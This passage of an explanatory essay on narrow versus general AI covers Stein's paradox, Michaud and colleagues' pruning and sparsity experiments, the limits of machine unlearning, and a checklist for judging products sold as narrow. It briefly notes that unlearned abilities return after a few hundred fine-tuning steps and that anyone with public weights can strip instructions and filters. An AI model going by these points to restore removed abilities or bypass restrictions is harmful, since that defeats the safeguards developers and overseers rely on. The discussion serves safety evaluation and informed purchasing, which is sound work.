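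The hardest objection to answer is that general training often produces better results. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this has some theoretical support from Stein's paradox, a result about estimating three or more unrelated quantities. Suppose someone measures $k$ such quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement $x_i$, but

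$$\hat{x}_i = \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\right)x_i$$

has a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. If the measurements are 1, 2 and 2, the factor is 1 − 1/9, and the estimates become 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. Each estimate uses all three measurements, although the quantities have nothing to do with one another.

The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of a particular quantity can get worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the paradox doesn't account for the computing required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Neither reply helps a buyer whose specialised system performs worse. Specialised controllers still do better than language models at ordinary traffic control, but general systems do best in fields such as coding and mathematics.

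El-Mhamdi and colleagues also concede that some tasks are hard to specify precisely. Nobody can write down complete rules for a good email, and people disagree about which posts a social network should remove. For such tasks, the researchers recommend specifying who decides and how, much as a constitution sets out how to change the law.

### Making a narrow model from a broad one

A developer who wants a general model's skill at one task without its other abilities could try to train a narrow model directly or extract one from the general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigated both approaches in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

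One experiment showed that a network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill. Each network received 64 ones and zeros, plus four switches. Each switch selected its own group of four digits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones in the selected groups was odd or even. With all four switches on, it had to check 16 digits. None of the 40 networks trained only on this 16-digit task learned it within two billion examples. When training also included the four tasks with only one switch on, 27 of 40 networks learned it.

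The small tasks probably helped because they provide intermediate results. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 3 ones, three of the counts are odd, so the total is odd. A network that has learned to check each group only has to combine four answers. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that many real skills do not need such broad training. They note that self-driving cars don't have to train on a broad collection of text.

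They then tried to cut a network down to one skill. They trained small networks on two separate families of these tasks, then pruned them by deleting the units that mattered least to one family. In many cases, a little further training also brought back some of the other skill, because the two skills shared units. How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random starting weights.

A penalty during additional training on the wanted skill worked better. It adds to the loss

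$$\lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

where $g$ stands for one unit's weights, $\theta_i$ for each of those weights, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. A unit with weights of 3 and 4 adds $5\lambda$, and it adds nothing only if both weights reach zero. This pushes whole units out of use. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

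They also compared pruning with training from scratch and with distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's outputs. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning reached the same accuracy with a smaller network and less data. It also did best for a language model specialised in the programming language Python. That comparison doesn't count the training of the general model, so it favours pruning only for developers who already have one.

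In the Python experiment, deleting random units worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant, once the model had trained a little more. Python skill therefore does not seem to be confined to a distinct set of units that a developer could keep while deleting the rest. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned digit and language models could do. They showed that pruning can make a model smaller while keeping the wanted skill, but not that it makes a real language model narrow.

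### Removing unwanted abilities

To remove a particular ability, such as knowledge of biological weapons, developers often use machine unlearning, which is further training designed to suppress that ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this can make models substantially safer, though they also lose some useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstand only a few hundred steps of training aimed at restoring the ability. The knowledge probably remains in the weights in some form, since a few hundred steps would rarely be enough to teach it from scratch.

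Leaving the material out of pretraining works better. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after pretraining did. It is still unclear which other abilities filtering can keep out, and it may be less effective for skills that a model can assemble from ordinary knowledge. Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning on a single subject is not a safe way to narrow a model either.

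### Checking a product sold as narrow

A buyer can learn more from four facts about a product than from the job in its name: what its model was pretrained on, what its interface permits, which tools it can use and who can retrain it. Here are the answers for three invented products:

| | Signal controller | Appointment assistant | Assistant for traffic engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None, only simulated junctions | Broad text | Broad text and code |
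| Interface | Queue counts in, one of four phases out | Free text in and out | Free text in, text and commands out |
| Tools | The lights at one junction | A calendar | Files, a command line and the internet |
| Who can retrain it | The city's engineers | Anyone, because the weights are public | The company that made the model |

The interface determines how easily a user can reach the abilities a model may have from pretraining. The appointment assistant may have learned a lot about chemistry, and its instructions alone may not stop it from answering chemistry questions. If it could only output a free time slot, that knowledge would be much harder to extract.

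Tools determine what the system can do beyond giving answers. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes Claude Code as a general-purpose agent because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. The engineers' assistant has the same tools, so it is general too, even if the city bought it only to adjust signal timings. Given permission and enough computing power, it might train a driving network.

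Anyone with access to a model's weights can remove its restrictions. People who download the appointment assistant's model can remove the instructions, disable the filters and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The company behind the engineers' assistant can prevent this by keeping the weights private, but it can still change the model. The buyer should therefore check the product again after every update, because a new model or an added internet connection can greatly expand what it can do without a change of name.
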